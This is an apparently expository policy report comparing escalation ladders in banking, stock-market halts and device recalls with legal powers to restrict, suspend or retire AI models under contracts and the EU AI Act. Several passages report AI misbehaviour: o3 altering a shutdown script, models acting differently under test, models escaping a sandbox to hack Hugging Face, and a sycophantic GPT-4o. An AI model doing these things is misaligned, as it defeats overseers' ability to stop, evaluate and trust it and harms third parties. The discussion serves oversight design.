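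A bank leaves the restricted categories once it restores its capital. A company that controls the bank must guarantee the recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average in each of four consecutive quarters, so one good quarter does not end the guarantee. If the insurance fund still suffers a large loss, an inspector general must report on why supervision failed.

These deadlines have not prevented costly failures. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after 2008. A bank's capital tends to fall only after bad loans have harmed it. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its regulatory ratios did not fully reflect the fall in the market value of its bonds. Customers withdrew about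 $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day, so the 45-day and 90-day deadlines never applied.

### Stock-market halts

US stock markets stop all trading in stages when prices fall sharply. They adopted these halts, called *circuit breakers*, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The trigger is now the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for at least 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops trading for at least another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), each can happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt, trading stops again only if the total fall reaches 13%. After a halt, the exchanges reopen with an auction, which gathers the waiting orders for each share and finds a price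 at which they can trade.

Regulators needed more than two decades to arrive at these numbers. The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, equal to 12% and 19% in 1988. By July 1996 share prices had risen so far that the same falls equalled only 4.5% and 7%, according to *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission order that made the current rules permanent. Regulators raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but in October 1997 the market hit both in one afternoon, and the industry thought the falls had been too small to justify a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, beginning at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010 the market fell 9% without triggering a halt, so in 2012 the first threshold came down to 7%.

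The new rules first halted trading in March 2020, four times in ten days. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came just after the market opened, so there was little earlier trading to compare. Prices also tend to swing most at the opening and settle down later, with or without a halt. The SEC accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm, since shares reopened in an orderly way and investors could trade normally again.

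Critics worry that circuit breakers can disrupt trading before a halt begins. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe a "magnet effect", in which the market becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold for a halt and so becomes more likely to reach it. In their model, some investors sell early because they fear being unable to sell during the halt. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the team compared the model with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market approached a threshold, and rose faster when the threshold was near. This supports the model's explanation but doesn't prove it, because falling markets tend to be volatile anyway. The exchanges' own study found no magnet effect, because prices in March 2020 kept falling past 7% after trading reopened but never reached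 13%. However, where prices stopped is weak evidence of how much selling the approaching halt had caused.

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day at 7%. It tripped on two of its first four days, the second time closing the market within half an hour of opening, and China then abandoned it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed prices from adjusting to news and contributed to volatility.

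### Medical-device recalls

The FDA divides recalls into three classes according to how dangerous the product is. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or whose risk of serious harm is remote. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause any harm. A company's misconduct does not move a recall into a more serious class. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves.

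If a company won't recall a dangerous medical device voluntarily, the FDA can use Part 810 of its regulations, *Medical Device Recall Authority*. The agency first gives the company a chance to consult. If it then finds a reasonable probability of serious injury or death, which the rules define as more likely than not, it may order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company can ask for a written review or a hearing, which the FDA ordinarily holds within ten working days of the order. Within 15 working days after the hearing, the FDA must confirm, change or cancel the order, or turn it into a recall. If the company asks for neither a hearing nor a review, the recall follows within 15 working days of the stop order. A company therefore ordinarily gets a decision within about five weeks, and the stop order protects patients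 in the meantime.

The FDA may not order a recall from individual patients. It also may not order a device removed from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available. The company can "correct" a device on site by repairing, adjusting or relabeling it. A recall order has no expiry date, so the company has to ask the FDA to end it, for example by showing that it has removed or corrected the device. The FDA must answer within 30 working days.

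Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* describes the mandatory recall power as "rarely used". Perhaps manufacturers recall devices voluntarily because they know the power exists, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. The FDA may also be reluctant to use it. Either explanation could account for the small number of orders, so that number doesn't show that the escalation sequence works.

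### Does AI have anything like a capital ratio?

Supervisors can base their actions on a bank's capital because the law also governs how banks calculate it. Under the U.S. Code's *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements*, bank accounting rules should reflect capital accurately and make prompt corrective action easier.

Some AI faults can be measured with a comparable number. The shop from the earlier example can count its double refunds, so a rule might require the provider to disable refunds once more than one in a thousand is wrong, and to restore them after a week with fewer than one in ten thousand wrong. The gap between the two thresholds would keep the function from switching on and off every few hours, much as the four-quarter rule keeps a bank from leaving supervision after one good result.

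Nobody has such a number for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. Test scores vary with the questions and with how much help the testers give the model, and a safe score on one test doesn't show how many attackers will succeed. Officials could instead make a reasoned finding, as the FDA does, but they couldn't use its threshold, because a trigger for rare disasters must account for their size as well as their probability. At the earlier example's one-in-10,000 daily chance of an epidemic, the total chance would not pass one half until the model had run for about nineteen years, although the expected loss would be $100 million a day from the start.

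A badly chosen numerical trigger can also be worse than none. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the study of circuit breakers, told Vereckey that a trigger based on price alone was probably a poor idea and that regulators should look for direct signs of a malfunctioning market. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) likewise found in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* that halts tied to a set level of volatility, not price, reduced the unwanted side effects. For AI, this favours triggers based on faulty answers or unauthorised actions over those based on user numbers or model size. A fixed threshold for computing power would also become outdated, as the point thresholds did. So would a spending threshold if computing got cheaper, because developers could build equally capable models for less money and fall below it.

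### When harm outruns the steps

The pyramid suits a regulator who has time to wait. With the invented figures from the earlier example, a filter brings a net benefit of $140,000 a day, so a regulator who spent two days on persuasion and two on a formal warning before ordering it would give up $560,000. That loss might be tolerable if persuasion usually worked and kept the provider willing to report its next fault. With the possible epidemic, the same four days would add $400 million in expected losses, and a later penalty could not undo any deaths.

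Where harm is fast and irreversible, it therefore makes sense to start with one of the most severe measures and ease it later. The UN's ceiling permits this because it requires no intermediate steps. The FDA also stops distribution before it holds a hearing. The provider of a hosted model might suspend it, test a saved copy, and restore functions one at a time as the results came in. The ceiling still applies, so a regulator could not start with a suspension merely because that was the easiest order to write.

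This approach puts dependent users at risk from the start. Device law offers the most useful rule for protecting them. Following it, a regulator could let hospitals keep using a faulty diagnostic model if losing it would endanger more patients than the fault does and no equivalent is ready. Police law offers similar guidance. UNODC cites *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities had planned the hostages' evacuation and medical care before using gas against their captors. A shutdown plan would similarly include a fallback for users who lose access.

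Fast measures also need rehearsal. Before each halt in March 2020, the exchanges and regulators opened a shared telephone call, and all of the listed securities, more than 9,000, stopped trading in time. About 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. Nobody can cancel an email that an AI agent has already sent. Stopping an agent mid-task can also create a new fault, for instance if it has taken a customer's payment but not yet ordered the goods. A very short deadline may force a blunter measure. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o, so under an order to act within ten minutes it would have had only quicker but cruder options, such as editing the system prompt or suspending the model.

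None of these timetables works for downloaded weights, because each holder runs a separate copy of the model. An exchange, by contrast, can halt trading in every share because all trades pass through institutions that follow the same rules.

### Resistance and anticipation

People who expect the next step will change their behaviour, and whether this helps depends on how they can respond. The polluting plants could avoid higher fines by buying cleaner equipment, which was the purpose of the fines. An investor who expects a trading halt can't stop the market from falling and can only sell before the halt, which makes the fall worse.

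Predictable AI interventions would encourage both precaution and evasion. A provider that expects stricter measures after repeated faults can test its updates more carefully, but it can also report fewer faults. This is a particular risk if the measures depend on the provider's own incident count, so that count needs independent checks. Knowing that a suspension may come can let a hospital arrange a backup, but it can also lead an attacker to act sooner. An authority could publish the kinds of harm that lead to a suspension, its usual length and the conditions for lifting it, while the provider kept the details of its detection methods secret. This would give hospitals the information they need most and withhold what would help attackers most.

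China's closely spaced thresholds show another risk. When two thresholds are close together, reaching the first makes people expect the second. If a provider's second warning nearly always led to suspension within hours, customers would start leaving after the first warning.

Unlike a capital ratio in bank supervision, an AI system might interfere with a measure imposed on it. In 2025 Palisade Research reported experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered a script that was about to shut it down. The model could do this because the experiment gave it access to the script. A provider can make this kind of resistance much harder by keeping the controls for accounts, computing power and software versions on machines that the model can't reach.

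Interference of this kind would also be a good reason to skip steps. A model that disables a limit on its own activity has shown a new and more serious fault, and a milder measure that depends on the same software may no longer work. As with police, resistance justifies more force when it adds to the danger. A provider that challenges an order in court hasn't made its model any more dangerous, so the challenge wouldn't justify skipping steps.

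A model that can anticipate tests causes more trouble when an authority is easing restrictions than when it is imposing them. A bank leaves supervision by showing that it has enough capital, and a device manufacturer by showing that it has corrected the device. An AI provider would show that its model now passes tests, but if the model can recognise a test and behave differently, passing is weaker evidence that ordinary use will be safe. Restoring access in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users, would give the authority evidence from real use before everyone depended on the model again.

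The table sets out which features of the five ladders an AI law could borrow.

| Feature | Taken from | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling set by the danger, with no duty to try every step | Police | Yes | Allows a fast start against grave harm and rules out shutdown over a trivial fault |
| Escalation in response to disobedience | Pyramid | For penalties on the provider | Removing the service punishes users who did nothing wrong |
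| Number that compels officials to act | Banks | For faults that somebody can count | No agreed measure exists for rare, catastrophic misuse |
| Leniency that lapses unless officials renew it | Banks | For suspected catastrophic risks | For ordinary faults, the restriction should lapse instead |
| Automatic halt with a fixed minimum length | Exchanges | For some actions of AI agents | Stopping mid-task can cause harm, and time alone does not repair a fault |
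| Immediate stop order, followed by a prompt hearing | Devices | For hosted models | Copies of downloaded models keep running |
| Finding that serious harm is more likely than not | Devices | Not for rare disasters | The expected loss can be enormous at a very low probability |
| No removal where removal is more dangerous, unless a replacement is ready | Devices | Yes | The provider must be able to identify the users concerned |
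| Return to normal after passing a test | Banks and devices | In part | A model may behave differently under test, so access should return in stages |

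## What limits a developer's power over its own system?

Escalation rules in other fields mostly bind public officials, but a developer that throttles or retires its own model acts as the owner. It usually needs no permission beyond its contract with the customer, who has bought only access to the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under these terms, OpenAI and its affiliates own all rights in the service, and OpenAI may end the service if it gives "advance notice and a refund for any prepaid, unused Services". OpenAI also promises 30 days' notice of harmful changes to the terms, but not of changes to the service. If it removes one model from ChatGPT and keeps ChatGPT running, it arguably breaks neither promise.

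The American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) reserves a wider power, allowing the company to "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services" at any time without notice. Anthropic promises only to try to give reasonable notice when it discontinues a service, and it accepts no liability for any of these changes. If a court awarded damages anyway, the terms would cap them at $100 or the customer's payments over six months, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

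American contract law adds little to these limits. Courts in California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms, read a duty of good faith into every contract, but they rarely use it to forbid what a contract expressly allows. OpenAI's terms rule out class actions, so a customer with a dispute must normally go to arbitration alone. The terms also cap what a customer can recover. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could get at most $240, and few people will go to arbitration for that amount.

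### European consumer contracts

Consumers in the European Union have firmer rights. *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, the Digital Content Directive, covers people who buy digital services for private use and most of those who provide personal data instead of paying. The provider must keep the service in *conformity*, which means that it matches the contract and works as consumers can reasonably expect. Article 19 covers changes the provider makes that are not needed for conformity.

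The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. The change must not cost the customer anything extra, and the provider must explain it clearly. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must also announce it reasonably in advance, in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the announcement or the change, whichever comes later. The customer does not have this right if the provider lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms.

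Suppose a student pays €240 for a year with an AI language tutor, and after three months the provider removes spoken conversation to save money. Even if the contract gives a valid reason for this, the student can leave and recover €180 for the remaining nine months. If the provider instead removes the function because criminals are using it to imitate other people's voices, the change may count as keeping the service secure, and Article 19's conditions would then not apply. The student might still have a claim, because a tutor that can't speak may no longer be what the provider sold.

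A proportionality test would require the provider to choose the mildest effective measure, but Article 19 does not. It also entitles the student to a refund, but not to get the tutor back. A refund is enough for someone who can easily find another tutor, but it does little for a person whose notes and daily routine depend on one system.

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a supplier change a service without a valid reason or, except on serious grounds, end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice.

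Anthropic's American clause would be hard to defend under those rules. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which took effect on the same day, is milder. Where feasible, Anthropic will give at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially reduce what the service does, and customers who leave because of a material change get a partial refund. The notice period does not apply when Anthropic must act urgently, for example to prevent abuse, obey the law or fix a security problem.

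OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also promise 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. OpenAI may suspend an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that a listed ground exists. It may change the service for legal or safety reasons, but also in the ordinary course of development. Almost any change would fit that last reason, so a court might not accept it as valid. However, the preamble to the Digital Content Directive mentions adapting to new technology, coping with more users and "other important operational reasons", which gives OpenAI some support.

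### American consumer law and the slowed iPhones

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This weighing resembles the balancing step of European proportionality. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce Section 5, but the states have similar laws, many of which let consumers sue.

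In 2016, the FTC's staff investigated Nest for switching off the servers behind the Revolv, a device for controlling household appliances. The shutdown made the devices stop working. The staff worried that buyers would not have expected this and could not have avoided the loss. They closed the inquiry without action, partly because Nest had sold few of the devices and was offering full refunds.

Apple's treatment of older iPhones had more serious consequences. In early 2017 the company released an update that slowed some phones with worn batteries to prevent sudden shutdowns. It explained this clearly only in December, after independent tests had revealed the slowdown. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million. It objected that Apple had pressed users to install updates without explaining the effects or giving them an effective way to restore their phones' performance.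 In 2020 Apple paid €25 million in France, because it had not told owners that updates could slow their phones, and $113 million to settle with more than 30 American states. It also agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle private lawsuits, without admitting wrongdoing.

The authorities objected mainly to Apple's concealment of the slowdown, which had the legitimate aim of preventing sudden shutdowns. None of these cases established a general ban on slowing phones. Apple later sold replacement batteries at a discount and let users turn the slowdown off. If it had done both from the start, with a clear notice, there would have been much less to complain about.

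A provider of a hosted model could make the same mistake by quietly using less computing power on each answer while charging the same price. Its customers would have a weaker claim than the iPhone owners, who owned the devices Apple slowed, and the change would be harder to prove because a model's answers vary from one request to the next. A provider may need to keep its detection methods secret from attackers, but that would rarely excuse hiding the restriction itself.

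### What business customers can negotiate

The shop with the faulty refund agent is not a consumer, so it depends mostly on its contract. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement lets customers terminate if an update materially reduces what the service does. OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. Terminating may be expensive, because the unpaid part of any minimum spend the customer has committed to falls due at once unless the customer terminates "for cause". It is unclear whether a worse product counts as cause.

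Under the same agreement, OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access only if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if this is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". In an emergency, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to tailor the suspension narrowly and to restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the problem. The contract therefore comes close to imposing a necessity test. If OpenAI's own update caused the double refunds, the shop has broken no rule, so OpenAI would have to show a legal requirement or an emergency to suspend it.

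Even if the shop wins that argument, it might not recover much money. Suppose it pays OpenAI $2,000 a month and loses $100,000 in profits during a wrongful suspension. The agreement generally excludes lost profits and caps other damages at the previous year's payments, which would be $24,000. Neither limit applies if OpenAI acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Anthropic's business terms are similar in parts. According to excerpts in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* (2026), Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a specific reason, but may end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. Another excerpt from ConductAtlas (2026) excludes liability for losses from a service suspension.

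A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for better terms, such as six months' notice before a model is retired, the right to stay on a tested version, and a fallback that the provider must keep ready. Smaller customers usually have to accept the standard agreement.

### Remote disabling of licensed software

Software companies were disabling their customers' programs long before language models were sold. A vendor in a payment dispute could send a signal or activate hidden code to stop the program without first going to court. American lawyers call this *electronic self-help*. Section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) restricts it. State law commissioners published UCITA as a model statute in 1999, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

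The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* forbids vendors to enforce their rights by electronically disabling a program in mass-market transactions, whatever the contract provides. In other deals, the vendor may disable the program only after cancelling the licence, and the Code requires the customer to have agreed separately to the term allowing this. Maryland Commercial Law also requires the vendor to give the customer a chance to fix the alleged breach before cancelling. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) also requires 15 days' notice and provides for judicial review. Even a vendor that meets these requirements may not disable the program if it has reason to know that doing so will substantially harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest by affecting people outside the dispute.

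Critics thought these protections too weak. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, pointed out that an email counts as notice even if the recipient is on holiday and doesn't read it until after the program has stopped. ACC also warned that a disgruntled former employee or a hacker could use the hidden shut-off code, and that the customer might then have no remedy against the vendor. Such people could also misuse emergency controls that a provider builds into an AI system.

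Section 816 would not protect most users of hosted models, even in Virginia. UCITA has separate rules for contracts for access to somebody else's computer, which let the provider cut off access after a material breach or whenever the agreement allows it. The rules differ because a vendor that disables a program interferes with the customer's machine, while a host stops only its own. But a hospital that loses its diagnostic model is equally affected wherever the model ran.

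The law has a similar gap for data. Maryland Commercial Law allows some automatic limits on software use but does not authorise any that lock customers out of information they hold themselves. A rule like Maryland's would not have helped the blocked ChatGPT subscribers who complained of losing their conversations, because those conversations were stored on OpenAI's servers.

An AI law could extend the safeguards of section 816 to hosted models in ordinary commercial disputes, where waiting 15 days costs the provider little more than unpaid fees. The delay would make no sense for a model helping someone attack a power grid. The section's protection for outsiders is also useful in urgent cases, because it would require the provider to consider a hospital's patients before cutting off the hospital's access.

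### When the developer has to act

Other rules require developers to intervene. Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the businesses that use it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

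Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but it largely lets them choose which measures to take.

Liability gives developers a further reason to act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if it still controlled the product and the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that hosts its own model nearly always has that control. Victims can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to private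 property and data, but not for lost business. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

American law is less demanding about recalls. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, a seller has a duty to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has voluntarily begun one. A company that leaves a known danger in place may still face claims for defective design or failure to warn. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the design of GPT-4o had contributed to his death.

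Under these rules, a developer's legal incentive to intervene depends on the fault. A developer that wrongly shuts down a consumer service will usually owe refunds or small capped damages, but one that leaves a fault that injures people may owe millions. The law therefore encourages developers to intervene too much when a fault could injure people, although O'Brien and colleagues worried that commercial losses would lead them to intervene too little. If the fault is double refunds, the contract may cap the developer's liability whether it acts or not, so commercial pressure probably matters more.

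The duty to act immediately rarely conflicts with the duty to give notice. Article 19 does not apply to changes needed for conformity, and Anthropic's European terms make an exception for urgent cases. The decision is harder when a developer only suspects a problem. It may be liable for injuries in the meantime if it waits 30 days and the suspicion proves right, but if it acts at once and is wrong, customers may argue that there was no emergency.

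### Who must correct a modified model?

These duties fall on the provider, and a customer can become a provider by changing what it bought. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, identify six ways this can happen under the AI Act, though some rest on their own reading of unclear provisions. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new data. The table applies some of the six ways to the online shop.

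| What the shop does | Its likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Builds a customer-service agent on the model | Provider of the agent but not of the model, with light duties such as transparency |
| Runs job applicants through a general chatbot | Provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system bought from another company | Provider of the modified system |
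| Fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a few thousand old conversations | Probably not a provider of the model |
| Retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used to create it | Provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification |

A modification of a high-risk system is *substantial* if the original safety assessment did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties for that system, including the duty to correct faults. The original provider must still cooperate, for instance by supplying technical information.

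The one-third threshold comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. If a developer used 30 trillion trillion calculations to train a model, another company could use up to 10 trillion trillion to modify it without becoming a provider under that test. Almost no customer will come near that figure. But a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, and many open-weight models have been altered this way. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If that organisation is not a provider, nobody has a duty under the Act to assess and reduce the new risk. They therefore propose combining a computing threshold with a check on whether the modification has created or increased a risk. Their test would cover more of the dangerous changes, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance whether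 it would count as a provider.

Hacker and Holweg also argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should count as a new manufacturer under product liability law. Proving who caused a fault may be difficult. Monique Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed, said that a claimant would have to separate the effects of the model, the data and the way the company supervised the system. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the unmodified model so that engineers can test both versions with the same requests. If only the modified version produces the harmful answer, the modification is the likely cause. A developer that deletes an old model may therefore destroy evidence that it or its customers later need.

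The rules on substantial modification can also slow down a provider's own repairs. If the provider of a high-risk system changes the weights to remove a fault, the system may need a new assessment before it can return to use. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider that includes its rollbacks and emergency filters there can use them without a new assessment.

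### Three interventions by OpenAI

When OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, consumer law gave users little ground to object. A European court would probably have treated the rollback as restoring conformity with the contract, because people can reasonably expect a chatbot not to endorse their harmful impulses. Article 19 would then not have required OpenAI to notify users or let them end their contracts. The faulty update was a harder case legally because it changed how the service behaved and, for some users, made it worse.

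No AI statute required OpenAI's rollback. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and Article 20 still does not apply. The duty of conformity gave European users a claim to a working service, and possible injury claims gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly. But it probably responded so fast, over one weekend, more because of public ridicule and concern for its users than because of any legal deadline.

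On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Companies that used the model through the API could continue to do so for the time being.

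The August removal is the most doubtful step under Article 19. OpenAI gave European users no time to prepare, so the removal was lawful only if any harm to their use of ChatGPT was minor. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment of that harm. OpenAI could point out that GPT-5 did better on most tasks. A user who missed GPT-4o's tone would have to show that tone was one of the service's main features, which is easier to argue for a companion than for a coding tool.

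The partial restoration resembled the Article 19 option of letting customers keep the old version. It met the no-extra-cost condition only for existing subscribers, since free users had to buy a subscription to get GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored the model because subscribers were angry and might cancel. The law did not oblige it to do so for anyone. At most, dissatisfied subscribers could have left with a refund for the unused part of their subscription, worth a few euros for a monthly subscriber.

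OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. Its present European terms promise 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. If the same term applied in February 2026, OpenAI complied only if losing GPT-4o was not a material harm. Altman's promise might have mattered in the United States, where the law against deceiving customers covers a company's public statements as well as its contracts. A claimant would have had to show that the promise influenced people who paid for ChatGPT and that two weeks was not plenty of notice. OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire the model because few people used it, and the lawsuits over GPT-4o may have given it a legal reason too.

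OpenAI's third intervention affected a model used by its own staff. In 2026 the company paused this long-horizon model, which was designed to work on a task for a long time with little supervision, and later restored it under monitoring. No customer had bought access to the model, so consumer law, notice periods and the rules on electronic self-help did not apply. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also largely exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

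California law covers internal use to some extent. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. The Act does not itself require a pause, but a developer could face a penalty for carrying on when its framework promised to pause.

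Ordinary liability law also protects people outside the company. According to TechTarget, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into the hosting site Hugging Face. A victim of such an intrusion could sue for its losses even if it had never been OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI's terms of use would not cap the damages.

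## How far may regulators in Europe and Asia already go?

A provider's contracts usually allow it to stop its own model, but a regulator needs a statute to stop someone else's. The EU AI Act has given regulators this power since 2 August 2026, with different rules for *AI systems* and *general-purpose models*. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, can do many kinds of tasks. An AI system is a finished tool that people use, such as ChatGPT or a program that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe toys and machines, supervise most AI systems. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

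### Restricting an AI system

The European Commission's edition of *Article 79* sets out the procedure for systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority couldn't use it against an agent that pays some refunds twice, because the error costs a shop money but threatens none of these. The Act's preamble, quoted in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and also present a risk.

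Suppose a call centre uses software that routes calls and infers from employees' voices whether they are angry or bored. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must evaluate whether the software complies. If it doesn't, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, while *recall* means returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A correction might be enough here, because the company could switch off the emotion function and keep routing calls.

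If the company does nothing, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the software on its national market. The Act calls these measures provisional but sets no end date for them. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures too, even if nobody outside the first country has examined the evidence closely.

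If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the measure was justified. It has six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The national measure stays in force meanwhile, so a company could lose half a year's business in that country if the authority wrongly banned its system.

Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Commission reviews each order and may propose a different measure, but it has no deadline. Under Article 83, even a paperwork fault such as a missing CE marking can lead to withdrawal or recall if the provider doesn't correct it, although the measure must be "appropriate and proportionate".

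Authorities also have powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The corrective actions it lists include making a product inoperable, as well as milder steps such as warnings and conditions on sale (EUR-Lex, 2024). If a product presents a serious risk, authorities must have it withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would remove the risk, or else prohibit its sale. That wording resembles the necessity step of the proportionality test. Under the regulation, the existence of a safer product is also no reason to consider a risk serious, so an authority couldn't treat an old model as a serious risk merely because its successor is safer.

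In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved supervision of many of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the AI Office alone now supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and AI in products such as medical devices.

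A national authority that suspects a fault in ChatGPT must therefore ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office may take four months to say whether it will. That would be too slow for a fault that is injuring people, but the AI Office can also act on its own initiative. Before it decides that a company has breached the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It may accept binding commitments from the company instead of finding a breach. If a company ignores an order to correct its system, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that comes to about €1.4 million a day.

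### Restricting a general-purpose model

The Commission usually starts by asking the provider for documents. If these are not enough to show whether the provider complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also do so to investigate a *systemic risk*, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert.

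The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also require the provider to switch off logs of their activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train its model to pass. These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

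*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider might, for example, promise to filter requests about dangerous viruses and to keep its model away from laboratory equipment until a further evaluation.

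Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for a recall, the most severe measure, than for a milder one such as a filter. The Commission can request a measure that reduces a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall if it finds one "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably reject the literal reading, because the Commission must act proportionately in any case and a recall is hard to justify on evidence too weak for a filter. Still, the article doesn't specify how strong the evidence for a recall must be.

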